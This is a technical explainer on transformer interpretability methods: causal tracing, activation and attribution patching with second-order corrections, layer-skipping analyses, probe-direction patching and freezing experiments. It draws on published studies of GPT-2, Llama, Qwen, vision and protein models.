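In 2022, Meng and colleagues ran the best-known sweep, on the 48-layer GPT-2 XL. They took 1,000 factual statements that the model completes correctly, such as one placing the Space Needle in Seattle, and added noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. The noise had three times the standard deviation of the embeddings, and they drew it ten times for each statement. The correct answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean runs and about 8.5% in the corrupted ones.

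They describe the results with two terms from mediation analysis. The total effect is the gap between the two unpatched runs, and the indirect effect of a state is the part of the gap that restoring this state closes:

$$\text{total effect} = P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}, \qquad \text{indirect effect of } h_i^{(l)} = P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}$$

Here $P$ is the probability of the right answer. Dividing the indirect effect by the total effect gives the recovery.

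The average total effect was 18.6 percentage points. Among single states in the subject, the largest average indirect effect was 8.7 points (47% of the total), at layer 15 and the subject's last token. The paper's appendix gives 15.0% as the average probability after this patch, which would make the effect about 6.5 points. Effects were also strong at the last token of the prompt in the last layers, where high values are guaranteed. Meng and colleagues call this the late site and consider it unsurprising. The discovery was the early site, in the middle layers at the end of the subject, because the architecture doesn't require one subject token to carry so much of the effect so far from the output.

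They then patched MLP and attention contributions separately to distinguish their roles. Restoring a single contribution had a negligible effect, so they restored ten consecutive layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring MLP contributions raised the average probability of the correct answer by up to 6.6 percentage points, for a run of layers centred on layer 17, while restoring attention contributions raised it by at most 1.6 points. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, where restoring a run centred on layer 32 raised the average probability to 16.5%. They interpreted these results to mean that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject and attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also froze the MLP contributions in a further experiment, which supported the claim about MLPs.

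The figures for states and contributions are not directly comparable. The 8.7 points come from restoring one state, which includes everything that the layers up to that point added at that token. The 6.6 points come from restoring ten MLP contributions together, from layers 13 to 22, most of which the model adds after layer 15.

Some texts also differ from the average pattern. When the model names the maker of "Windows Media Player", the states that matter most are at "Windows", not at the last word. When it names the headquarters of "Mitsubishi Electric", the states at "Electric" make little difference. The best layer also varies, and choosing it separately for each text raises the probability by about 11 points on average, to 19.5%. Zhang and Nanda found a year later that corrupting the input with noise and measuring the effect by probability both tend to exaggerate the peak at the last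 subject token.

The roles of MLPs and attention differ among later models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the tracing on 17 models, using 100 facts that each model knew. At the last subject token, early MLPs had the strong effects in the GPT and LLaMA models, while early attention layers had them in Qwen models and a DeepSeek model based on Qwen. But when the researchers put corrupted values back into those attention layers, the effect of a restored state hardly fell. They attribute this mismatch to the method, and a cruder test, in which they set the contributions of five layers at a time to zero, again pointed to attention. Two of the three experiments therefore support the importance of attention in Qwen.

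### When the effect vanishes

In most sweeps, the effect at an early token falls to zero well before the last layer. Ben Artzy and Schwartz (2024) show this in *Attend First, Consolidate Later* with the question "What is the capital of Italy?". In three 32-layer models, they replaced the state of "Italy" with the state of "France" from the same layer of another prompt. Patching in the lower layers changed the answer to "Paris". Each model had a clear transition point, and with patches in about the top third of the layers, all three still answered "Rome".

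Patching the state of "Italy" after layer 22 changes what attention in layers 23 to 32 can read from that token, but it doesn't change what the first 22 layers have already copied to later tokens. If those tokens already contain the information needed for the answer, the patch won't change it. The state of "Italy" may still contain information about the country at that point, even if no later computation that affects the answer uses it.

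The effect can also fall in stages. In the toy network, attention copies information from token 1 in both layers, so the recovery in token 1's column drops from 1 to 1/3 and then to 0.

Ben Artzy and Schwartz tested the explanation with a much blunter change, replacing the states of all tokens except the last with random vectors of the same length. On 194 questions about capitals, making this change in roughly the top 30% of layers left accuracy normal, while making it much earlier reduced accuracy almost to chance. In another test, they stopped updating the earlier tokens' states after a chosen layer, so all higher layers used the old states. The models still performed well when the updates stopped about halfway up or later. So in the layers between these two points, the last token still draws on the earlier tokens but no longer needs their states to be up to date.

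The depth of the transition depends on the task and the model. On sums of single-digit numbers, a model trained for mathematics kept its normal accuracy only when the random states were in the top 10% of its layers, and its accuracy rose gradually with depth instead of jumping. On questions about a given paragraph, random states kept Mistral-7B below its normal accuracy, however late the layer.

A vanished effect can mean that the tokens that matter for the answer have finished using the state, or that later layers remove the inserted difference from the token's own state. A map of outputs cannot distinguish these causes. The vanished effect does not show that the state never mattered, or that the answer is complete at that layer.

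### From a reasoning token to the answer

The same handover occurs in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *From Reasoning to Answer*, studied three small models trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. One prompt contains the question "Considering sides of pentagon, which is correct: 5 or 6?", and its counterpart replaces "pentagon" with "hexagon". Each prompt also includes the model's own reasoning and answer to the question. These texts differed in length and format, so the researchers padded them and gave them matching endings, including a short phrase in the reasoning that states the result.

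Patching the token in this phrase that differs between the two runs gave a recovery of up to about 0.5 in the logit difference. This effect faded in the middle layers, where another appeared at "boxed" and "{", the tokens just before the final answer. This fits a separate finding by Zhang and colleagues that, in each model, the heads that attend most from the answer to the reasoning are mainly in the middle layers.

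An effect of 0.5 is large for one token, but it is not enough to change the answer, and a patch that only damages the computation can produce the same score. The rest of the reasoning still came from the destination run, which may partly explain why the effect did not reach 1. The effect was stronger when the phrase in the reasoning contained the same "boxed{" as the answer, which suggests that heads that continue repeated patterns help carry the result across in that case.

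### The cost of a sweep

A sweep takes one forward pass (a run of the model from input to output) for each of the two prompts and one more for every cell. With $L$ layers and $T$ tokens, that makes about $LT + 2$ passes, or roughly 4,800 for a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. A program can avoid some of the computation by reusing states that the patch cannot affect, since a patch affects only about a quarter of the grid on average. A finer sweep that patches each of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 attention heads at each of 100 tokens takes 120,000 passes for a single pair of prompts.

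Nanda's attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. Let $h$ be a state in the corrupted run, $\tilde{h}$ its clean value and $m$ the measure of behaviour. Then

$$m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}} \;\approx\; (\tilde{h} - h) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial h}$$

with the derivative taken in the corrupted run. This derivative, the gradient, lists how fast $m$ changes with each number in the state. Software computes the gradients for all states and contributions together in one backward pass, the procedure that also drives training, at about twice the cost of a forward pass. Two forward passes and one backward pass therefore cover every cell. For the 120,000 head patches, Nanda estimates that this is 30,000 times faster.

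The gradient estimate saves computation by treating the model as linear. In the toy network's corrupted run, both MLPs are off, and the output rises by 1 for each unit of token 1's input. The clean input is 2 higher, so the estimated effect is 2. The true effect is 3 because the second-layer MLP switches on halfway through the change, which the gradient at the corrupted input doesn't reflect.

### Where the approximation fails

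In GPT-2 small, Nanda found that attribution patching agreed well with real patches for the outputs of heads and most whole layers, but poorly for the first MLP and complete states. The method relies on a linear approximation, which works best for small changes, and overwriting a whole state is a large change. The map still had roughly the same pattern. A sweep over states has few enough cells for exact patching, and the approximation is least accurate there. Nanda recommends using attribution patching to find candidates, which can then be checked with real patches.

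For example, *Too Late to Recall* (2025) reports attribution sweeps in which every language model tested had an early site at the tokens that name an entity and a late site at the last token. Vision-language models built on these language models had only the late site. The paper then used real patches, inserting MLP outputs from the language models into the early layers of the vision-language models to test whether this would restore their recall of facts.

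Nanda suspected that much of the error for complete states came from layer normalisation, which rescales each state before a component uses it. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues tested this in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) by removing the nonlinear part of the rescaling from GPT-2 small and fine-tuning the model to work without it. On 480 indirect-object prompts, the estimates for states were no more accurate than in a model given the same amount of fine-tuning with its normalisation intact, so other nonlinear steps must cause most of the error.

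Attribution patching can fail almost completely to approximate real patching. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.006 between the two on 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts. Its alternative keeps the formula but replaces the gradient with a coefficient computed by different rules, which, for example, treat the attention proportions and the normalising scale as constants. This raised the correlation to 0.956 with the same amount of computation. The gains were smaller for attention outputs, and the rules have to suit each model's architecture.

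Accuracy in one model does not guarantee accuracy in another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares the two methods in models that control robots. The correlation was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089 in π0.5, which was not statistically significant.

### A second-order correction

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace the error to the way the rest of the network responds to a patch. A correction based only on the curve of the patched neuron's own function made matters far worse, with errors above 750%. They instead add the next term of the Taylor series for the whole downstream network. With $\delta = \tilde{h} - h$ for the change, $g$ for the gradient and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives of $m$,

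$$\text{corrected estimate} = g \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta$$

The matrix $H$ would be enormous, but the calculation needs only the product $H\delta$, which takes one additional backward pass. For large changes, the method divides $\delta$ into equal steps and recomputes both terms at the start of each step.

They measured the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. Four of their results for attention heads show how much the benefit varies:

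| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected in one step | Corrected in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |

In Llama, five steps remove 82% of the error on the indirect-object task but less than a tenth of the error on facts. In Pythia-410M, the patches are so large that a single step overshoots and doubles the error, and five steps leave it only slightly below where it started.

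The toy network shows why several steps can help when a one-step correction does not. Its MLP has a sharp bend instead of a smooth curve, so the second derivative in the corrupted run is zero and the one-step correction leaves the estimate at 2. Three steps raise the estimate to 2.67 because the last step starts beyond the bend.

The size of the second-order term also helps identify unreliable estimates. Zhang and Wang divide it by the first-order estimate, ignoring signs, to get a reliability score, where a high value means that the estimate is doubtful. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. In GPT-2, one head that detects repeated names ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching. Its score of 1.32 marked the estimate as doubtful, and the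 second-order correction moved the head up to 12th.

The correction cancels much of the original reduction in compute. One backward pass yields the gradients for every component, but the second-order term has to be calculated separately for each one. Zhang and Wang put that calculation at one forward and two backward passes, while an exact patch of the same component takes one forward pass. By that count, patching a component whose estimate is in doubt would take less compute than correcting the estimate.

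The same two researchers and a colleague do rely on exact patches in a follow-up, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026). They observe that on a single prompt, the errors in many components' estimates have the same sign. They patch a small sample of components exactly, shift all the unmeasured estimates by the sample's median error, and use the remaining computing time to exactly patch the components with the largest estimates. For MLP neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this left 17% to 26% less error than using the same computing time only to patch the components with the largest estimates.

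A component's error also tends to recur from prompt to prompt, so a correction learned on some prompts can work on others. On factual prompts, such a correction cut the error in average effects by 75% to 79% in two models. But in one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the error by 52% on the indirect-object task. Zhang and colleagues suspect this happened because the training measurements favoured components with large estimates, and so may have misrepresented the components' usual errors.

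## Measuring the change in later states

When a patch stops affecting the output, a map of outputs doesn't show whether later layers no longer use the state or have removed the inserted difference. A researcher can find out by examining the states between the patch and the output. The patched run already computes these states, so the only extra work is to store them and subtract the matching states of the unpatched run. One patched run then gives the effect on every state the patch can affect.

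### Carried change and computed change

Let $\Delta$ stand for a value in the patched run minus the same value in the unpatched run. Subtracting one run's update rule from the other's gives

$$\Delta h_j^{(k)} = \Delta h_j^{(k-1)} + \Delta a_j^{(k)} + \Delta m_j^{(k)}$$

Applying this repeatedly, from layer $k$ down to the patched layer $l$, splits the change in a later state into two parts:

$$\Delta h_j^{(k)} = \underbrace{\Delta h_j^{(l)}}_{\text{carried}} + \underbrace{\sum_{n=l+1}^{k}\big(\Delta a_j^{(n)} + \Delta m_j^{(n)}\big)}_{\text{computed}}$$

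The carried part is the inserted difference, which the residual stream passes upwards unchanged. The computed part is the sum of the changes in what later layers add. The carried part is $\tilde{h} - h_i^{(l)}$ at the patched token $i$ and zero at every other token, because the patch changes only token $i$'s state at layer $l$.

The split is exact for patches of any size if the model adds contributions to the stream without rescaling the sum. Llama and Qwen models meet this condition because they normalise only the copy of the state that each component receives. The original BERT normalises the stream after each addition, so the carried part changes length from layer to layer.

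The toy network from the section on patching one state has examples of both parts. Each row below overwrites one layer-1 state and follows token 2's final state:

| Patch after layer 1 | Total change | Carried | Computed by attention | Computed by MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted run, token 2 from 1 to 2 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted run, token 1 from 0 to 2 | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Clean run, token 2 from 2 to 1 | −2 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
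| Clean run, token 1 from 2 to 0 | −2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The first two patches have the same effect on the output, but the first doesn't change what any component of layer 2 does. The new value passes along the residual stream and becomes the output.

A difference that persists at the patched token doesn't show that any later layer used the state. Even if no later component responded to the patch, the difference would reach the final layer unchanged, and at the last token of a prompt it would also reach the unembedding matrix and could change the prediction.

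A difference that shrinks at the patched token is more informative, because some component must have cancelled part of it. A change at any other token is also evidence that later components responded to the patch, because attention must have carried information there from the patched token, directly or through another token.

However, a component's response may be unrelated to the task. Components normalise their input, so nearly any change to a state slightly alters all the numbers they receive. Adding a random vector of the same length as the change can again serve as a control.

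Because of the causal mask, information that moves from token $i$ to later tokens never returns to it. The later states of token $i$ therefore depend only on the inserted value and on the unchanged states of earlier tokens.

### Four readouts

Researchers have measured the change in later states in four main ways. Below, $c_j^{(k)} = a_j^{(k)} + m_j^{(k)}$ is everything that layer $k$ contributes at token $j$, and $w_k$ is the direction of a probe, a linear function trained to predict some property from the states of layer $k$.

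| Readout | Quantity | How the carried part enters |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the change | $\lVert \Delta h_j^{(k)} \rVert$ | Counts in full |
| Change in a layer's contribution | $\lVert \Delta c_j^{(k)} \rVert \,/\, \lVert c_j^{(k)} \rVert$ | Does not count |
| Shift along a probe's direction | $w_k \cdot \Delta h_j^{(k)}$ | Counts as far as it lies along $w_k$ |
| Derivative | $\partial h_j^{(k)} / \partial h_i^{(l)}$ | Appears as an identity matrix when $j = i$ |

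The simplest measure is the size of the change. *Chaos in reason* (2026) reports that a small disturbance around one token of a language model typically grows quickly in the first few layers, stays level through the middle layers and shrinks in the last ones. Its size in the middle layers is almost proportional to its original size, with a fitted exponent of 0.993. This doesn't hold for very small disturbances, because 16-bit arithmetic can't represent the differences. Replacing a whole state is a much larger intervention and may not follow the same rule.

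The size of the difference alone can mislead in two ways. It combines the carried and computed parts, and it has no natural scale, because the states usually get longer with depth. A difference of constant length is then a shrinking share of the state, so the cosine similarity between the patched and unpatched states (the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way) rises towards 1 even if no layer removes any of the difference.

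The derivative describes what happens to an infinitely small change. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) works it out for a layer with a single attention head and no MLP. In the notation used here,

$$\frac{\partial h_i^{(l+1)}}{\partial h_j^{(l)}} = \delta_{ij} I + \alpha_{ij} W_O W_V + \big(\text{effect through the proportions } \alpha\big)$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The first term is the carried part. The second is the change in the value that the head copies from token $j$. The third arises because a changed state also changes how much the head draws on each token.

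In the toy network's corrupted run, the derivative of token 2's final state is 1 with respect to its own layer-1 state and 0.5 with respect to token 1's layer-1 state. In the clean run, where the MLP is active, these derivatives are 2 and 1. Like the gradients in attribution patching, the derivatives are reliable only for small changes to the run in which they are computed.

How much of a small change is carried forward unchanged depends on the layer. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed exact layer-by-layer derivatives for three language models on 1,000 text samples. They subtracted the identity matrix from each layer's derivative and compared the size of the remainder with that of the full derivative. In Llama 3.1 8B, this ratio fell from 0.963 to 0.518 with depth. In early layers, the computed response to a nudge in a random direction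 is much larger than the nudge itself, while in late layers the carried part is larger. The ratios aren't shares of a total, because the sizes of the two parts don't add up to the size of the whole. We should expect a difference to persist in late layers, so its persistence is weakest there as evidence that the model uses it.

They also multiplied the derivatives of successive layers to track a small change from the first layer to the last. In Llama 3.1 8B, all the layers together passed on the equivalent of only about seven of 4,096 directions, while the last layer alone passed on about 436. In OLMo 3 7B, the figure for all layers was about 326 before training and 42 after, so the narrowing is mostly learned. Two early patches with mostly different values may therefore produce similar changes in the final state if they agree in the few directions that the layers amplify.

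Computing the full derivative takes one backward pass for each number in the state, according to *Jacobian Scopes* (2026). If one projection of the final state is enough, a single backward pass gives that projection's sensitivity to every input token.

A derivative from one prompt also reflects that prompt's peculiarities. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) averages the derivative of final states over many token positions and 1,000 prompts, and uses the result to translate an intermediate state into words. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out that an average of derivatives may not behave like any of the individual derivatives. The average is suited to describing a model's general tendencies, but the effect of a particular patch has to be determined from the run being patched.

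### Which later layers respond when one is skipped

The second readout ignores the carried part, which makes it the most direct test of whether later layers respond. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, used it to ask which layers build on the work of earlier ones. They ran a prompt through the model and stored all states. Then they ran it again without layer $s$, so that the next layer received what layer $s$ would have received, and measured how far this changed the contribution of each later layer $k$:

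$$\frac{\lVert c_j^{(k)} - \bar{c}_j^{(k)} \rVert}{\lVert c_j^{(k)} \rVert}$$

The bar marks the run with the skipped layer. A value of 0 means layer $k$ added exactly what it would have added without the skip. They kept the highest value over all tokens and prompts because a deep computation might need some layers only occasionally.

Skipping layer $s$ is equivalent to a patch that sets $h_j^{(s)}$ to $h_j^{(s-1)}$ at every token, replacing the layer's output with its input. The inserted difference is $-c_j^{(s)}$, the negative of the layer's contribution. In the toy network's clean run, skipping layer 1 leaves token 2 at 1 instead of 2, which is the patch in the third row of the first table. Layer 2 then contributes 1 instead of 2 at that token, a relative change of 50%.

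Csordás and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Llama 3.1 70B, using ten random problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model strongly changed the contributions of later layers, while skipping one in the second half changed them little. Yet layers in the second half mattered about as much for the model's predictions as the early ones did. This is possible because the residual stream can carry a late layer's contribution to the output without any other layer building on it.

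They then separated the effects on different tokens by skipping the layer only up to a chosen position in the text and measuring only the tokens after it. The carried part is zero at those later tokens, so any effect on them must pass through attention. With this restriction, the second half of the model had almost no effect on later contributions, apart from a few layers at the very top. Its effect on predictions at those tokens was also much smaller than the first half's.

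They think the first half gathers and combines information, while the second half adjusts the probabilities for the next token. To support this, they used the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix to an intermediate state as though it were the last one. The resulting predictions began to approach the model's actual predictions at about the depth where the layers stopped affecting future tokens.

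Skipping a late layer may also be a milder intervention than skipping an early one. In the same model, the length of a layer's contribution relative to the state drops sharply around the middle layers. Because components normalise their input, removing a contribution that makes up a smaller share of the state disturbs them less. The weak effects could come from smaller contributions, from less sensitive later layers, or from both. In each case, the later layers depend little on what the skipped layer added. But the experiment doesn't show that they would be as weakly affected by a larger change at the same depth, such as patching in a state from another prompt.

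To find layers that build on each other directly, Csordás and colleagues also removed layer $s$'s contribution from the input of a single later layer and left the layers in between at their normal values. (Their text describes this procedure, but their printed formula subtracts the whole state instead of the contribution.) On future tokens, only a few pairs of layers, often far apart, showed strong effects. These pairs may form mechanisms such as induction heads, which continue patterns that occurred earlier in the text.

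The last experiment, "residual erasure", again measures the effect on the output. It replaced one token's state at one layer with an average state from the dataset and recorded the largest change in the probabilities of the answer tokens. On a simple arithmetic problem in Llama 3.1 8B, erasing any token's state changed these probabilities until about the middle of the model, and hardly at all after that. Tokens from later steps of the calculation did not stay important to a later layer than tokens from earlier steps. A question requiring two facts gave less clear results, but erasing states in the second half of the model again had minimal effect.

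### How general the weak second half is

Csordás and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 405 billion parameters and, less strongly, in Qwen 3 models. The conference version of *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* adds the OLMo 2 family. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) applied the method to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and found that these models also underuse their depth.

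Qwen 3 32B is a partial exception. Its late layers have little effect on future predictions, like those of the other models, but its early layers also hardly build on each other across tokens. They accumulate information in the residual stream until about layer 40, where a single layer moves much of it to later tokens, so patches at layers 10 and 35 could have similar effects on those tokens.

*From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on protein models, which process chains of amino acids instead of words. The study covered 26 models from seven families and used 40 protein sequences for the skipping experiments. Many of these models have no causal mask and learn by filling in hidden amino acids, so they have no "future tokens". The researchers instead hid 15% of the sequence, skipped the layer at some positions, and measured the effect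 at hidden positions where they had not intervened. As in the original design, the carried part is zero wherever they measured the effect.

Late layers again had weak effects. In the ESM2 family, the difference was visible in the model with 35 million parameters, clear from 150 million up, and strongest at 15 billion. So weak effects in the second half of the layers are not specific to text or to next-token prediction. But the models without a causal mask also had a region of weak effects among the early layers. In ESM3, which also processes protein structure, the weakest effects were mainly in the earliest layers. In ProGen3, which activates only some of its parameters for each token, the pattern did not strengthen with size.

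*Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* reports that transformers use their depth more effectively if they start out shallow and gain layers in the middle of the network during training.

The related claim that harder problems don't use more layers is less certain. Csordás and colleagues found no increase in the layers used for harder mathematics problems or for questions that required more facts, using 20 examples for each level. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) tested the claim with stories about family relationships, varying the number of links that had to be combined to reach the answer. Its measurements also show that later layers contribute less relative to the state. But its patching experiments indicate that models generally spread the transfer of information between tokens over more layers when there are more links to combine. The evidence was limited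 for ordinary pretrained models and clearer for models fine-tuned on the task. The boundary between the two halves may therefore shift with the prompt, so a boundary measured on one task is only a rough guide to another.

### One direction followed through a vision transformer

The third readout follows a single property instead of the whole difference. In *From Edges to Depth*, Sanghavi (2026) applied it to a vision transformer trained to classify images. The model divides an image into 196 square tiles, which serve as tokens, and processes them in 12 layers with states of 768 numbers. For each layer, Sanghavi trained a linear probe to predict how far the scene in a tile is from the camera. (The paper calls this distance "depth", which could be confused with the depth of a layer.) The most accurate probe, at layer 8, was off by about 0.9 metres on average in indoor scenes.

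The patch then replaced only what the probe reads. If $\hat{w}_L$ is the direction of layer $L$'s probe, scaled to length 1, the patched state is

$$h' = h + \big((\tilde{h} - h) \cdot \hat{w}_L\big)\, \hat{w}_L$$

where $\tilde{h}$ comes from another image. The other 767 dimensions keep their values. Sanghavi did this for 20 pairs of images with large differences in distance, and measured how far the prediction of each later layer's probe moved towards the other image. The effect at the patched layer is 1 by definition.

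| Patched layer | One layer later | Two layers later | After layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.121 | 0.050 | 0.006 |
| 5 | 0.535 | 0.323 | 0.057 |
| 8 | 0.764 | 0.399 | 0.181 |
| 11 | 0.483 | – | 0.483 |

Sanghavi argues that later layers must partly overwrite the distance signal and derive it again from the rest of the state, because the patch's effect falls. If the stream merely carried the information, the effect would stay near 1. On this reading, a patch after layer 8 lasts longer because the middle layers encode distance in a more stable way.

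The argument assumes that all the probes read the same direction, but each layer has its own. Suppose that no later layer responds to the patch, and the inserted difference arrives at layer $T$ unchanged. The part of it that lies along the new probe's direction is

$$\big((\tilde{h} - h) \cdot \hat{w}_L\big)\,\big(\hat{w}_L \cdot \hat{w}_T\big)$$

The last factor is the cosine similarity of the two directions. Apart from differences in how the probes are scaled, the measured effect would equal this cosine. For example, if layer 8's probe reads the direction $(1, 0)$ and layer 9's reads $(0.764, 0.645)$, a patch of length 1 along the first direction registers as 0.764 on the second probe, even though nothing has been overwritten or derived again.

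Sanghavi gives no cosines between the probes, so the published results don't show which of the two explanations is right. Work on language models makes the second one plausible. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), the directions of probes in adjacent late layers had cosines of at least 0.8, while early directions were almost perpendicular to late ones. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) compared a concept's direction at the start and end of the range of layers in which it forms, and found an average cosine of 0.285 across 493 combinations of concept and model. If the vision model's probes behave similarly, a change of direction could account for much of the decline, including the sharp drop after layer 1. Separate training runs would also give somewhat different directions, even if the model encoded distance the same way throughout.

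Projecting the later difference in the stored states onto the *original* direction $\hat{w}_L$ would answer part of the question, because it removes the effect of switching probes. If the result stays at 1, later layers have not changed the difference along that direction, and if it falls, they have cancelled some of it.

*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) made this measurement in a language model after injecting a chosen vector into the stream. The projection onto the injected direction fell exponentially over the following layers, so layers do sometimes remove an inserted difference. The paper concludes that the network weakens disturbances, which goes slightly beyond what the projection shows, because the layers could also have moved the information to a new direction and cleared the old one. Sanghavi's reading holds only if the computed part pushes the probe's prediction back towards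 the original image's distance.

A property can also be readable from a direction that later layers do not act on. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, compared two directions for each of a set of mathematical concepts. One distinguishes texts about the concept from other texts, and the other most strongly raises the score of the concept's name. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the cosines between the two directions ranged only from −0.06 to 0.11. Sanghavi likewise acknowledges that removing the distance direction shows that it matters to the probe, not that the model uses it to classify images.

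### How far a disturbance spreads

Comparing the size of the change across tokens, instead of layers, shows where a disturbance spreads. *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning* (Miyanishi and Morimura, 2026) makes this comparison in two small models, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) and the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which solve puzzles by applying the same transformer modules repeatedly. Both models keep a high-level and a low-level state for each cell of a puzzle. HRM updates the two states with separate modules, while TRM uses one module for both. The states' names do not establish that the high-level state handles the overall plan and the low-level state the local details.

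To test this, they added random noise to one cell's vector and measured the resulting change at every cell. Their locality score is the share of the total change that falls within the disturbed cell's neighbourhood. In a maze, the neighbourhood extends one step along the path. In Sudoku, it is the 3 × 3 box. In ARC-AGI, a set of coloured-grid puzzles, it is the connected object. They used 30 to 50 examples for each combination of model and puzzle.

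In all six combinations, disturbances to the high-level state stayed at least as local as those to the low-level state. The difference was largest for TRM on mazes, at 0.580 against 0.032, and negligible for HRM on Sudoku, at 0.374 against 0.371. So the high-level state does not act globally within one cycle of updates. The picture can change when the disturbance passes into a later cycle, as the scores for TRM's high-level state show:

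| Puzzle | Expected by chance | Within a cycle | Across cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.026 | 0.580 | 0.039 |
| Sudoku | 0.111 | 0.193 | 0.210 |
| ARC-AGI | 0.314 | 0.754 | 0.434 |

After the disturbance crossed into another cycle, it was almost evenly spread on mazes and much less concentrated than before on ARC-AGI. Both results fit the proposal that repeated local updates build up a solution to the whole puzzle. On Sudoku, the disturbance did not spread out further.

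The neighbourhood includes the disturbed cell. In Sudoku, it covers 9 of the 81 cells, which gives the chance level of 0.111. Any noise that the residual connections carry upwards at the disturbed cell counts as local change, even if no component responds to it. This carried noise alone doesn't guarantee a high score, since TRM's low-level state scores barely above chance on mazes. A score that left out the disturbed cell would measure the spread to other cells more cleanly, because the carried noise is zero at those cells. A state copied from another puzzle could also show which information travels, which random noise can't.

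Miyanishi and Morimura also calculated derivatives, which gave a different ranking in HRM. On mazes, the derivative was more concentrated on the same cell for the low-level state (0.331) than for the high-level state (0.225). Part of the disagreement may arise because the derivative score counts only the cell and not its neighbours. Miyanishi and Morimura treat the derivatives as a description of the model's structure and base their causal claims on the noise experiments.

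They found a similar mismatch in MTU3D, a much larger model that locates objects in indoor scenes. Inside its encoder, both the derivatives and the attention proportions were larger for nearby objects, but restoring an object's state affected nearby objects no more than expected by chance. That experiment measured the model's predictions, not its later states, so the states may have changed locally in ways that the predictions didn't reflect.

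## Separating the routes by which a state acts

A change in a later state shows that the patch affected that state, but not by which route. In the toy network, token 1's input affects token 2 through attention in layer 1 and again in layer 2, and the layer-2 MLP responds to the sum. Patching this input from 0 to 2 in the corrupted run changes token 2's final state from 1 to 4, which is the combined effect of all the routes. Researchers can separate the routes by freezing, which stops chosen components from responding to the patch, or by path patching, which lets the patch reach only chosen components.

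### Freezing

To freeze a component is to hold its contribution at the value it had before the patch:

1. Run the destination prompt without a patch and store the contributions of the components to be frozen.
2. Run it again with the patch. At each frozen component, insert the stored contribution in place of the new one.
3. Compare the output with that of an ordinary patch at the same location.

All other components respond to the patch as usual. The difference in step 3 is the part of the effect that depends on the frozen components' response.

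In the toy network's corrupted run, the layer-2 MLP contributes 0 at token 2. With this MLP frozen, the two attention layers still add 1 each, and token 2 ends at 3 instead of 4. Freezing the layer-1 attention instead gives token 2 a final value of 2, because the sum no longer exceeds the MLP's threshold. The loss is 2, although the attention layer itself adds only 1. The loss from freezing a component thus includes any effect its response would have had through other components.

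### The frozen-MLP experiments

Meng and colleagues used freezing in 2022 to examine the role of MLPs in factual recall. As in their other experiments on GPT-2 XL, they added noise to the subject and restored one clean state at its last token, but they also froze the MLP contributions at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring a state in the lowest layers then no longer affected the answer, while restoring one in higher layers kept most of its effect. They did not see this difference between layers when they froze the attention contributions instead.

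With the MLPs frozen, later layers at that token receive only the restored state and whatever attention adds. If a low-layer state no longer helps restore the answer, its effect must have depended on later MLPs, whereas a higher-layer state that still helps already contains what the answer requires. Meng and colleagues therefore treat the low-layer states as inputs to the MLPs that retrieve the fact, and the higher-layer states as containing those MLPs' outputs.

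Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues repeated the test in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) on GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, using 501 facts that it completes correctly. Freezing the MLPs again greatly reduced the effect of low-layer states. This reduction became smaller after layer 8, and freezing attention did not shift the curve of effect by layer. They therefore chose the MLPs in layers 3 to 8 for MEMIT, their method of editing many facts at once.

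The inference is limited because freezing a component creates a combination of values that no natural run produces. In the toy network, a sum of 3 after attention always comes with an MLP contribution of 1, but freezing combines it with 0. In GPT-2 XL, later layers receive a clean subject with MLP contributions computed from a noisy one. Those contributions may favor a wrong answer, so part of the loss could come from this conflict rather than from the missing recall.

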